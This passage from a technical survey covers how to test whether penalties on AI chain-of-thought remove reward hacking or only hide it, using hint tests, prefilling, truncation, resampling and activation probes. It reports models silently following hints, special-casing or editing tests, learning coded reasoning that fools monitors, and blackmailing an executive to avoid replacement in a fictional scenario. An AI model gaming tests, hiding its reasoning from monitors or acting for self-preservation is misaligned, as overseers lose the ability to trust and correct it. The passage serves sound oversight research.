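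Models had already become more likely to admit using a hint when developers moved to reasoning models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested seven types of cue. The reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than any of the non-reasoning models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also found some evidence that training with reward models, which score how good an answer looks, makes responses less faithful.

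By contrast, OpenAI's recent models have become less likely to mention the hints they follow. GPT-5 did so fairly often, whereas the GPT-5.6 models often follow wrong hints and rarely mention them. Outsiders can see only summaries of these models' reasoning, and the summaries may leave out some mentions. However, OpenAI itself reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. That finding is not a measure of how often the models mention hints.

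Mention rates have therefore risen in some model families and fallen in at least one, and there is no industry-wide trend to use as a baseline.

### Training that changes use and mention separately

The 2025 experiments by Turpin and colleagues are the clearest evidence that training can change how often a model follows cues without a matching change in how often it admits doing so, and vice versa. Their model, Llama 3.1 8B, is not a reasoning model, so they prompted it to think step by step. Before the reinforcement learning described earlier, they fine-tuned two of the three versions on only two of their seven cues, the black square and a wrong first answer that they had forced the model to give.

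Verbalization fine-tuning aimed to make the model admit that it had followed a cue. When the model switched answers without crediting the cue, Claude Sonnet 4 edited the reasoning the model had written for the question without the cue, so that it changed course and named the cue as the cause of the switch. The model then trained on the edited text. The other version was meant to resist cues. It trained on its own reasoning from the question without the cue, even when the prompt contained one, so it learned to answer as if the cue were not there.

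These are the averages for the five held-out cues. The columns for later training show the rates after reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following all seven cues.

| Version | Followed the cue | Mentioned it | Silent following | Mentioned it after later training | Silent following after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 8% | 9% | 11% | 88% |
| Trained to resist cues | 2.5% | 4% | 2.5% | 1% | 99% |
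| Trained to admit following them | Slightly over 10% | 43% | 6% | 94% | 6% |

Before the later training, verbalization fine-tuning had raised the mention rate fivefold but hardly changed how often the model followed cues. Training the model to resist cues cut following by three-quarters and also halved the mention rate. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the fall in admitted cue-following came from the change in behaviour and one-third from the change in mentions. The contribution from mentions is uncertain, because a following rate of 2.5% gives only 25 cases in 1,000 questions, and a mention rate of 4% among those cases is a single mention.

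At this point, the resistant version silently followed the cues less than half as often as the other version, so someone choosing between them would probably have preferred it. But its resistance did not last once the reward favoured following the cues, and its mention rate fell to zero for three of them, including the professor and the leaked metadata. Turpin and colleagues point out that even one admission can alert a developer to a hack that would otherwise go unnoticed.

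They repeated the experiment without rewarding three of the cues. All three versions still came to follow those cues, in 68% to 72% of cases. The version trained to admit using cues mentioned them 74% of the time. It followed them silently 15% of the time, compared with 63% for the original and 66% for the resistant version. Both following cues and admitting it had carried over to cues that were not rewarded.

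The admissions became less useful as training went on. At first, the model often named both the hinted answer and the one its own analysis supported. Later, it mostly noted only that it had a hint. Turpin and colleagues also warn that on tasks where a hack takes planning, encouraging a model to write about hacks might lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found a similar separation on arithmetic problems with hints that were right often enough to be worth following. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints, while its mention rate stayed low and unstable. Four changes to the training method raised the mention rate substantially. They also made the answer depend more on what the model wrote about the hint, so the mentions were more than added text. These differences were not visible in overall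 accuracy, which levelled off at about 75% under ordinary training and most of the alternatives, the score a model would get by following the hints.

### Running the test before and after a penalty

A developer can run the hint test on the same three models as in the earlier comparison, using the same questions, hints and judge for each. Each question's hint should point to a wrong answer that none of the three models gives without it.

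Suppose the model trained on the task reward alone produces the figures from the example above. A penalised model might then produce either of the other two rows:

| Model | Switches to hinted answer | Switches to other answers | Mentions | Cases the hint caused | Mention rate, uncorrected | Mention rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 300 | 60 | 75 | 270 | 25% | 28% |
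| Penalised, removal | 60 | 60 | 8 | 30 | 13% | 27% |
| Penalised, silencing | 300 | 60 | 8 | 270 | 3% | 3% |

Both penalised models mention the cue eight times, but they differ in their number of switches. The chance correction matters most when a penalty works, as the middle row shows. Half of that model's 60 switches are due to chance, so its uncorrected mention rate is about half that of the comparison model. A developer who skipped the correction would think the penalty had made the model less likely to mention the cue when it used it. Even the corrected rate is imprecise, because eight mentions in 30 cases give a 95% interval of about 12% to 46%, before allowing for error in the estimate of chance switches.

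Recent models resist some of the older cues, so having fewer cases is a growing problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, seldom follows a user's wrong opinion, though it still follows leaked grader code fairly often. Models usually switch answers more often on harder questions. But Anthropic found that models mention the cue less often on harder questions, so the developer should keep the difficulty the same for each model.

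The cues in the test must differ from those the penalty targeted, for the same reason that developers hold out tasks. A model penalised for mentioning leaked metadata may have learned to stop mentioning, or stop following, only that kind of cue. The choice of cues made a large difference in Turpin and colleagues' results, even though the cues were fairly similar. Verbalization fine-tuning raised the mention rate from 1% to 54% on the two cues it used, and from 8% to 43% on the held-out ones. After the later training, the rate of silent following was 0.3% on the two fine-tuning cues and 6% on the others, so testing only on the fine-tuning cues would have understated the rate on the others by a factor of 20.

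A reasonable set of cues would include a penalised cue for reference, the same kind of cue in new wording, several kinds that the penalty did not cover, and a cue that arrives through a tool. If the model mentions only the penalised cue less often, the monitor can still catch it relying on other influences. If the model mentions all of the cues less often but follows them as often as before, the penalty has probably taught it to leave out its influences in general.

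Some of the cues should also test for behaviour similar to what the penalty was meant to stop, because a model that ignores a professor's opinion may still special-case its tests. For the weekday function, the developer could leave a file of expected results, with one weekday wrong, where the model will read it. A correct calendar algorithm would not return that weekday, so if the model's code does, the model probably copied it from the file. The developer can then check whether the model says in its reasoning that it used the file, and compare the result with a run without the file.

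A planted cue may make a model suspect that it is being tested. Gema and colleagues found such suspicion in the reasoning in 14.1% of Kimi K2.6's runs when the user's message stated the preference outright, but the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models. When they excluded the runs that showed suspicion, the gap between user messages and tool results barely changed. A developer should report results with and without such runs, because a penalised model that recognises the test may ignore a cue that it would follow in ordinary use.

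## Whether an unmentioned hint means hidden reasoning

Hint tests usually count a chain of thought as unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the text does not credit it. Zaman and Srivastava object to this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025). A transformer spreads its computation across the whole network, so a short text has to compress it and leave things out. An account that omits the hint may be incomplete but accurate about the steps it reports. If they are right, figures such as Anthropic's 25% for Claude and 39% for R1 measure how much the models report, and are weak evidence of whether what they report is true.

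*Faithfulness as Information Flow* also separates completeness from other properties of a chain of thought. If a model has learned to use a hint but does not mention it, the paper classes the omission as a completeness failure.

### Evidence that silent chains still affect the answer

Zaman and Srivastava gave three small instruction-tuned models (3 to 8 billion parameters) multi-step reasoning questions with hints. The hints were a professor's opinion, leaked metadata and black squares beside the suggested answers. When the models switched to the hinted answer, about 80% or more of their chains of thought did not attribute the answer to the hint. This held for every model, dataset and hint. The researchers then applied other measures to the chains that did not mention the hint's influence.

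One measure replaces the model's whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using the text. The results varied widely. The answer changed in 61% of the cases where Llama-3.2-3B didn't mention the black-squares hint on one dataset, but in none of the 83 cases where Gemma didn't mention the professor hint on another.

In a second measure, the model is trained to forget one step of its reasoning and then answers the question again without a chain of thought. The chain counts as faithful if forgetting at least one step changes the answer. The measure applies only where the model originally gives the same answer with and without its chain, so a pass suggests that the text expresses something the model relies on, but not that the model had to write it down. More than half of Llama-3.2-3B's testable chains passed in every setting, but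 Gemma's pass rates were mostly much lower.

The third measure, causal mediation analysis, separates the hint's direct effect from the effect that passes through the text. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hint, original chain) − p(no hint, original chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, chain written under the hint) − p(no hint, original chain)

Suppose p is 0.10 with no hint and the original chain. Adding the hint but keeping that chain raises p to 0.40, a direct effect of 0.30. Removing the hint but using the chain the model wrote with the hint present raises p to 0.35, an indirect effect of 0.25. That last run doesn't include the hint, so the increase must come from the chain's text alone.

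The professor hint's indirect effect, through the reasoning text, was clearly above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the text did not mention the professor. Leaked metadata mostly affected answers directly, while black squares mostly affected them through the text.

However, text can influence an answer and still mislead a reader about the reason for it. In one example, a model influenced by a hint reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear of obstacles. The argument helped produce the hinted answer, but a reader would conclude that the model had misunderstood the question.

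Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains of thought that followed the hint would mention it. With the professor hint, this chance approached 0.9 for Gemma at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. With the other hints, it barely rose as k increased. They read the increase as a sign that the model can mention the hint but often leaves it out.

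The increase is weak evidence for this, because any mention rate well above zero would produce an increase. If a model mentions a hint in 10% of its chains, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. A rate near zero would produce the flat curves. The calculation is more useful for planning an audit, since a developer who can run the same prompt 16 times may find an admission that a monitor reading one run would miss.

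The paper also repeats most of the tests on two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, using two of the datasets. Replacing Qwen's chains that didn't mention the hint with dots changed the answer in 72% of cases with the black-squares hint on one dataset, but in only 12% with the professor hint on the other. When the hint was leaked metadata, the chains Qwen wrote made the hinted answer less likely. Reasoning models may therefore behave differently, but one such model on two datasets is a small sample.

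The judge also missed 69% of the real mentions in 100 cases that the researchers labelled by hand, so some of the "silent" chains did credit the hint. But the results of the first two measures hardly changed when the researchers kept only chains with no hint-related words.

### Why an omission matters whatever its cause

An omission matters for judging a penalty whenever it hides the behaviour from a reader. If a coding model special-cases its tests and the monitor misses it, the developer releases the same faulty code whether the model abbreviated its reasoning or concealed something. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives examples in which the two properties diverge. In one study, a monitor with full information about the task failed despite causal evidence bearing on faithfulness. In the other, a monitor succeeded although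 nobody had verified that the reasoning was faithful.

Compression also doesn't easily explain a difference between two models, because the penalised model and its comparison model both have to summarise their computation. If the penalised model mentions special-casing in 7.5% of cases and the comparison model in 75%, on the same tasks and at similar length, the penalty is the more likely cause. Compression could still explain the difference if the penalty made all of the reasoning shorter. A developer can check for this by counting mentions of a harmless detail, such as the name of the test file. If those have fallen by a similar proportion, the model may be leaving out detail in general.

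The cause affects what a developer can do next. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) builds on a distinction by Emmons and colleagues (2025) between reasoning as rationalisation and reasoning as computation. A model that is rationalising already has its answer and can leave the real reason out of the text, whereas a model that is computing needs the text to reach its answer. Emmons and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini models. The models often followed a simple hint and frequently concealed it. When they had to calculate the hinted answer from a rule, they followed the hint only slightly more often than chance, and often mentioned it when they did.

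Researchers cannot tell which of these is happening from the mention rate alone, so they change the text and see how that affects the answer.

### Writing the start of the reasoning

In prefilling, a tester writes the first part of the chain of thought and lets the model continue. If the model's answer follows from the inserted text, the model relied on that text to reach it.

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, used this test after training with a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, to track which side of a coin was up through a series of flips, and penalised words it normally used for this. The wording of the reasoning changed, and the model still solved the task. It might have stopped using the text and begun to track the coin internally, or it might have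 used the new wording to track the coin as it had used the old.

To tell these apart, they started the model's reasoning with a statement of the coin's position in the model's new wording. They used the same position for every prompt, whether or not it was correct.

| Start of the reasoning | Accuracy on 320 prompts |
|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | 98% |
| Neutral opening, no position stated | 98% |
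| One side stated | 56% |
| The other side stated | 55% |

If the inserted position is right for half the prompts, relying on it completely would give 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. On that assumption, the fall to 55–56% means the model followed the inserted text in nearly nine runs out of ten. The neutral opening did not lower accuracy, so the interruption itself did not cause the fall. The penalty had changed the model's wording, but the model still used the same method.

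The experiment shows that this can happen under conditions that favoured it. The penalty matched text against a fixed list, which is easier to evade than a language model that checks for meaning. The task was harmless and hard for the model to do without writing. Only one of the three training runs in the main experiment succeeded within six hours.

A prefill that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends heavily on the task. In Jia and Mu's experiments with planted errors, a wrong number rarely misled Gemma on grade-school mathematics, but led it to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on harder multi-step arithmetic. When the final answer was right, their judge could not reliably tell ignored errors from corrected ones. It classed 4.0% to 89.2% of these cases as ignoring the error, depending on its instructions. A model trained to reason also followed planted errors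 less often, apparently because it had learned to check its work. Such a model may rely heavily on its written reasoning and still recover from a bad prefill.

The origin of the inserted text matters too. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had little effect on average. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had generated them at that point, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

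This can mislead someone testing a penalised model. If the tester inserts the old, penalised phrases, the model may ignore them because it no longer writes that way, and the text will seem not to matter. Skaf and colleagues avoided this problem by using the model's current wording.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Truncating a model's reasoning tests how early the model could have earned the reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) turned this test into TRACE, a detector for reward hacking, in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (ICLR 2026). TRACE relies on the assumption that a hack is usually easier than the real task. For example, a model that copies a leaked answer can do so almost at once, however long it continues reasoning afterwards.

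TRACE cuts a chain of thought at several points, forces the model to answer immediately at each one, and records the average reward there. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the chain kept. Since that share runs from 0 to 1, the score equals the average reward over all possible cutting points.

For the weekday function, the reward might be the share of tests passed, averaged over several forced answers. In this invented example, straight lines join the five points:

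| Run | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General solution, hard for the model | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Special-casing the tests | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| General solution, easy for the model | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

Wang and colleagues use the model's average score before reinforcement learning as the threshold. If that average were 0.40, TRACE would correctly clear the first run and flag the second, but it would also flag the third, which is honest. A high score shows only that the model could earn the reward without most of its reasoning, which is true of easy tasks as well as hacks.

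They tested TRACE on Qwen2.5 models that had learned to exploit planted loopholes. In mathematics, either the prompt disguised the answer as a problem number, or a faulty checker accepted any negative number. In coding, either the prompt contained the solution, or the checker accepted any program with a certain keyword. They counted an answer as a hack if the model failed once they closed the loophole or replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one.

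Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with larger models that read the reasoning. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. They report gains of over 65% against their strongest monitor in mathematics, a 72-billion-parameter model, and over 30% against a 32-billion-parameter monitor in coding. In one mathematics test, TRACE came close to a perfect 1.0, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In the matching code test, TRACE reached 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1.

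The faulty checker shows why the monitors did badly. The models reasoned through each problem normally and added a minus sign at the end, so the text looked much like honest work. When TRACE forced the models to answer early, their answers were already negative. The length of the reasoning, by contrast, did not distinguish hacking models from honest ones.

TRACE can also help a developer find an unknown loophole. Wang and colleagues tested this on training data in which about a quarter of the problems had leaked answers. They sorted the responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. The model identified the problem numbers as the difference. It did not find the loophole when they grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead.

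The method has several other weak points besides easy tasks:

- On multiple-choice questions and some puzzles, a model can guess from the options, so its reasoning contributes less even when nothing leaks.
- Some models keep writing long after they have settled on a correct answer, which raises the score of honest runs.
- If the starting model already hacks, the threshold is too high and misses later hacks.
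- A model that writes no reasoning at all cannot be scored, which happened with one of the coding models.

A hack that takes many steps also gets a low score, because the model can't complete it from the early part of the chain alone. Text monitors did better on these hacks. When Wang and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, the largest monitor caught more of the hacking because the model tended to write the calculation out. But a penalty on the reasoning could remove that advantage by changing how the model writes about the hack.

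None of these models was trained with a penalty on its reasoning, so the results do not show how TRACE performs after such training. In principle, a penalty that removed the hacking should lower the score to that of a model trained without loopholes, while one that removed only its mention in the reasoning should leave the score high. The comparison needs tasks that are still hard for the model, because a model that has learned to write proper calendar algorithms easily will score high on the weekday function whether or not it still special-cases elsewhere.

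TRACE is also a poor candidate for a training reward. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high scores would produce models that hack only after a full chain of thought, though they did not test this.

### Regenerating the text many times

Resampling keeps the reasoning up to a chosen point and has the model rewrite the rest, often a hundred times. Unlike truncation, it lets the model continue reasoning. If the outcomes change once a sentence is included, that sentence affected them.

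The main study, by Macar and colleagues, examined reasoning chains that follow a hint without mentioning it. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion made a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the suggested answer. For each question, they picked one chain that gave this answer and never mentioned the professor. They then copied the chain's first sentence, then its first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time.

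The more of the chain they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually climbed gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, and that word is a common sign that it is about to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint biases many small choices about which facts to recall and when to double-check. On this account, the model does work through the question, but with a bias, so a monitor looking for one false statement may find none.

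Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They gave 100 moral dilemmas to Qwen3-1.7B, with and without a cue that favoured one verdict. The cue raised agreement with that verdict from 37% to 95%. At least one step lastingly changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% of those with it. In most responses with the cue, the outcome was fixed before the model began to write.

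Much of the difference may come from the design of the tests. Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt while resampling, so it could still affect the answer regardless of the reasoning text. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so it could affect the answer only through that text. The same chain of thought could therefore seem to influence the answer in the second test but not in the first. Testing whether the text alone can produce a behaviour requires removing whatever prompted that behaviour.

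Resampling can also miss text that the model needs. If a model would write the same necessary calculation every time, regenerating it changes nothing, so the calculation's measured effect is zero. The coin's position in Skaf and colleagues' experiment might well look unimportant under resampling, although replacing it with an incorrect position made the answer wrong.

Models often restate an idea later if the tester removes it only once. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the model stopped restating the idea before they measured its effect. They applied this method to the blackmail scenario with four reasoning models. Statements about self-preservation, such as that the model's survival takes precedence over ethics, disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

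A developer might most want to penalise statements of self-preservation in a model's reasoning, but in these tests removing them hardly changed what the models did. Penalising them would probably make such statements rarer but leave blackmail about as common.

A reader cannot easily pick out the important sentences either. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the model wondered twice, in very similar words, whether it had made an error in a geometry problem. The first remark had no effect, but the second raised the chance that the model would give the answer it ended up giving from about 52% to 94%. Noise in the measurements limits how well any judge can score at finding such sentences, and their best untrained judge scored far below that limit. Judges trained to find them did better, but mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer.

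Comparing many chains of thought can reveal an influence that no single chain mentions. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate, changing only the name on the résumé. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in this kind of task, but the names changed which points the model raised, such as whether the candidate was overqualified. These differences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black female and White male candidates across eight résumés, although the result was statistically significant for only five.

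Testing every sentence in a 50-sentence chain with 100 samples each takes 5,000 runs, so resampling is better suited to studying a few cases closely than to routine monitoring.

### Reading the results together

A developer can combine several of these interventions, as Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, do with three simple ones. They delete the reasoning, paraphrase it, or replace it with reasoning about an unrelated problem, and each time measure how likely the model is to give its original answer. For deletion, the score is:

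necessity = (ln p_original − ln p_deleted) / −(ln p_original + ln p_deleted)

If deleting the reasoning cuts the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, the score is 0.91. Scores near 1 mean that the model depends on the reasoning. But the scale exaggerates small changes when the starting probability is close to 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 scores 0.67, so the probabilities should appear beside the score.

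To check the method, Liu and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think to have known faults: deciding the answer before reasoning, reasoning in coded wording, or writing irrelevant text while solving the problem internally. Each fault showed up on the measure designed for it. But the paraphrase measure weakened later in training on one task, and some models lost accuracy as they acquired the fault.

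A developer can use the same interventions to test a penalty by measuring how often the model special-cases, rather than how likely it is to repeat an answer. The table assumes that the comparison model often special-cases on the same tasks.

| Special-casing after the penalty | Reasoning deleted | Reasoning paraphrased | Unrelated text instead | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As common as before | Continues | Continues | Continues | The model does not need the text, and the penalty removed only a remark |
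| As common as before | Drops | Drops | Drops | The model needs the text and depends on its particular wording |
| As common as before | Drops | Continues | Drops | The ordinary meaning of the text still carries the behaviour, so a better monitor might detect it |
| As common as before | Drops | Continues | Continues | The model uses the extra computation that writing allows, but not what it writes |
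| Much rarer | Stays rare | Stays rare | Stays rare | The behaviour has gone, at least on these tasks |

The second row is the pattern to expect after a penalty like the one Skaf and colleagues used, although they tested it by prefilling rather than paraphrasing. In the third row, a monitor may still have trouble detecting the influence if it is spread over many slightly biased steps, as in the nudged chains.

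Deleting or replacing the reasoning can also disrupt a model because the change is unfamiliar, and it makes honest solutions harder for the model to find. The developer should therefore apply each intervention to the comparison model too, and compare the effects on the two models.

No row covers the case where special-casing is rare after the penalty but returns when the developer deletes the reasoning. In that case, the model has kept the habit, and something in its reasoning may be suppressing it. This could happen with training like Apollo Research's, which taught models to cite written rules before acting. The improvement would be real in normal use, but it would depend on the model continuing to write that reasoning and act on it.

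## Comparing the written reasoning with a probe of the model's activations

The tests so far involve reading the model's text, or changing it and observing the effect. A developer with access to the network can also record the model's activations as it produces the text. A probe converts these activations into a score for each run, which the developer can compare with the monitor's assessment of the chain of thought.

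### How a linear probe works

For every token it processes, a transformer computes a long list of numbers at each layer, called its activations. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 36 layers with 4,096 numbers in each. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To find w and b, the developer collects activations from many runs and labels each run by what the model did, without using its reasoning. The developer then fits w and b, usually with logistic regression, so that hacking runs get high probabilities and honest runs get low ones.

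Suppose h has only two numbers, and fitting gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A run with activations (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. A run with activations (0.5, 1.0) scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27.

The developer still needs to choose the probability above which the probe flags a run. They can test the probe on 1,000 honest runs that weren't used to fit it and set the threshold so that only 10 exceed it, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 180 of 200 new hacking runs exceed the same threshold, the probe's recall is 90% at that false-alarm rate.

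The choice of tokens determines what the probe can show. A probe applied to the tokens of the submitted code may simply recognise a hard-coded table, which a judge could also find by reading the code. To detect a decision that the model never wrote down, the developer has to apply the probe to the tokens of the chain of thought.

A run has many tokens, so their scores also have to be combined into one. Averaging works if signs of the behaviour last through the whole run, but it hides brief ones. For example, if eight tokens score 1 and the other 592 score 0, the average is only 0.013. Some probes therefore average only the few highest scores.

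### Following both scores through training

The developer fits the probe before applying the penalty, then uses it unchanged at every checkpoint. If the starting model rarely hacks, the hacking examples can come from the model trained on the task reward alone.

The table continues the special-casing example. It assumes a monitor that catches every mention, and a probe with 90% recall and 1% false alarms.

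| | Behaviour rate | Monitor flags | Probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 36.6% |
| After: removal | 4% | 3% | 4.6% |
| After: silencing | 40% | 3% | 36.6% |
| After: mixture | 20% | 3% | 18.8% |
| After: silencing, with probe recall down to 10% | 40% | 3% | 4.6% |

After training, the monitor's figure is the same in all four cases. The probe distinguishes the first three, but neither measure distinguishes the last row from removal. If training removes only the mention of the behaviour and changes the model so much that the probe stops working, both measures wrongly indicate that the behaviour is gone.

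Single runs can show any combination of the two scores:

| Probe | Monitor | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model hacks and its reasoning mentions it | Little, if the code confirms it |
| High | Low | The model hacks silently, or the probe is reacting to something else | Whether the code contains the hack |
| Low | High | The model considered the hack and rejected it, or one of the detectors is wrong | Whether the code is honest |
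| Low | Low | The run is honest, or both detectors missed the hack | The probe's recall on newly labelled runs |

*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that adding a text monitor to the reward at first made models more capable and better aligned, but that with too much optimisation they learned to hide their hacking. The models were closed, so outsiders could not examine their activations.

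*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports experiments on open models. Linear probes on the reasoning tokens kept high recall after the models had learned to fool the monitor. This is the case in the second row of the table above, so the training had removed signs of hacking from the text but left information about it in the activations.

MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, is the more informative of the paper's two settings for judging a penalty, because a model there could have stopped hacking and still earned the reward. It also provides honest solutions that can be used to count false alarms. The probes were never part of the reward, so training did not directly favour fooling them.

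The paper also found that hacking made the activations at the reasoning tokens diverge from those at the answer tokens. A probe fitted on one set may therefore work badly on the other.

### Detecting shortcuts while the model writes code

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a detector from the activations that Qwen3-8B computes as it writes code. They collected 173,561 attempts at competition programming problems, each with up to three rounds of writing and testing. The model could edit the test file in one version of the task but only its solution in the other.

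GPT-5.4 judged most attempts from the final files and test results, recording whether the model had tampered with the tests, hard-coded outputs, special-cased inputs or bypassed the evaluation. The remaining attempts had failed the tests without editing them, so a rule labelled them honest. A person, helped by a language model, audited 305 attempts and agreed with 97% of the labels.

The labels include failed shortcuts as well as successful ones. When the model could edit the tests, only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in the training data succeeded, meaning they passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Detectors trained only on those successes mostly ranked other shortcuts below honest work, with AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65. The same kinds of detector scored at least 0.946 when trained on all attempts. A developer who fits a probe only on shortcuts that earned the reward could therefore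 miss a penalised model that still attempts shortcuts but fails.

These are the AUCs on 239 new problems for detectors trained on all attempts:

| Detector | Editable tests | Read-only tests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Simple features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Activations and file features | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Qwen3-8B as a prompted monitor | 0.672 | 0.995 | 0.785 |

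They also tried self-report probes, for which they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and read its activations after a fixed "Yes". These probes had AUCs of 0.990 and 0.993, close to the combined detector's 0.997, but at a 1% false alarm rate they missed 7–9% of shortcuts, while the combined detector missed 1%.

The original prompts told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary. To see whether the detectors depended on this wording, Jiang and colleagues removed it and applied the same detectors unchanged. With read-only tests, shortcuts fell from 22% of attempts to 0.9%, and the detectors still caught 70–87% of the 37 that remained. With editable tests, shortcuts stayed about as common, and the detectors caught 76–96% of them. But the threshold chosen to flag 1% of honest attempts now flagged up to 3%, so a developer should reset it for each kind of prompt.

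Activations add little when the hack is obvious in the output. The simple file features, which needed no access to the network, did almost as well as the activations here. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a smaller experiment in which Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to exploit a loophole planted in a mathematics checker. A probe detected this almost perfectly, but a simple text search could also find it, because the hack copied a value from the prompt.

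Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows the value of keeping a probe out of training. They penalised the model using a classifier based only on the words and word pairs in the model's files. The classifier's AUC on passing solutions fell from 0.96 at first to 0.14 by step 240. By then the model had mostly removed the comments from its shortcuts, and the classifier missed 339 of 344. Cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. An activation probe not used in the reward flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

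The text was code and comments rather than a chain of thought, and a word-based classifier is easier to fool than a language model. Still, the classifier's results alone would have suggested that the penalty had worked.

### What else a probe might detect

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, which may not be the behaviour itself. For example, it may detect a cue in the prompt whether or not the model used it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with hints and kept the cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint. Their probes of the activations at the end of the reasoning identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20–25% for guessing. Accuracy was high even when the model had not followed the hint.

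A probe fitted to separate prompts with and without a hint would therefore flag many runs in which the hint changed nothing. Putting a hint in every run controls for this. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer with runs in which it would have given that answer anyway. Their probes distinguished the two groups better than GPT-5-nano did when it read the full text. Even when applied before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text. However, GPT-5-nano is a weak monitor by current standards, and these probes were non-linear.

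The probe might also be partly detecting wrong answers, because a model that would have picked the hinted answer anyway is more likely to be right than one that switched to it. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used a benchmark where people had labelled reasoning as faithful or unfaithful, and 69% of the unfaithful cases had wrong answers. Using only whether the answer was wrong to predict unfaithfulness gave an AUC of about 0.70. This was as good as or better than any of the automatic metrics they tested, though a language-model judge did better. Testing the probe separately on right and wrong answers would address this problem.

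A probe can also predict hacking just by identifying the problem, if models nearly always hack some problems and never hack others. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare hacking and honest runs on the same problem, then average the AUCs over problems. In the editable-test data, three problems accounted for 80% of the successful exploits. A text classifier trained on such exploits had an AUC of 0.93 when all problems were pooled, but only 0.74 within problems.

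The source of a probe's training examples can also make its results misleading. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one version of a model on reward-hacking examples and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions' activations. This classifier could learn to detect the fine-tuning rather than the hacking. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling individual runs from one model. On answers from models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two kinds of data, the classifier's outputs still matched GPT-4o's judgements fairly well, with F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.95.

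The probe might also be detecting format or length rather than hacking, for example if hacking runs are shorter. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) controlled for transcript length and number of messages in their large set of deception examples. A developer can do the same and also test the probe on prompts with a new layout.

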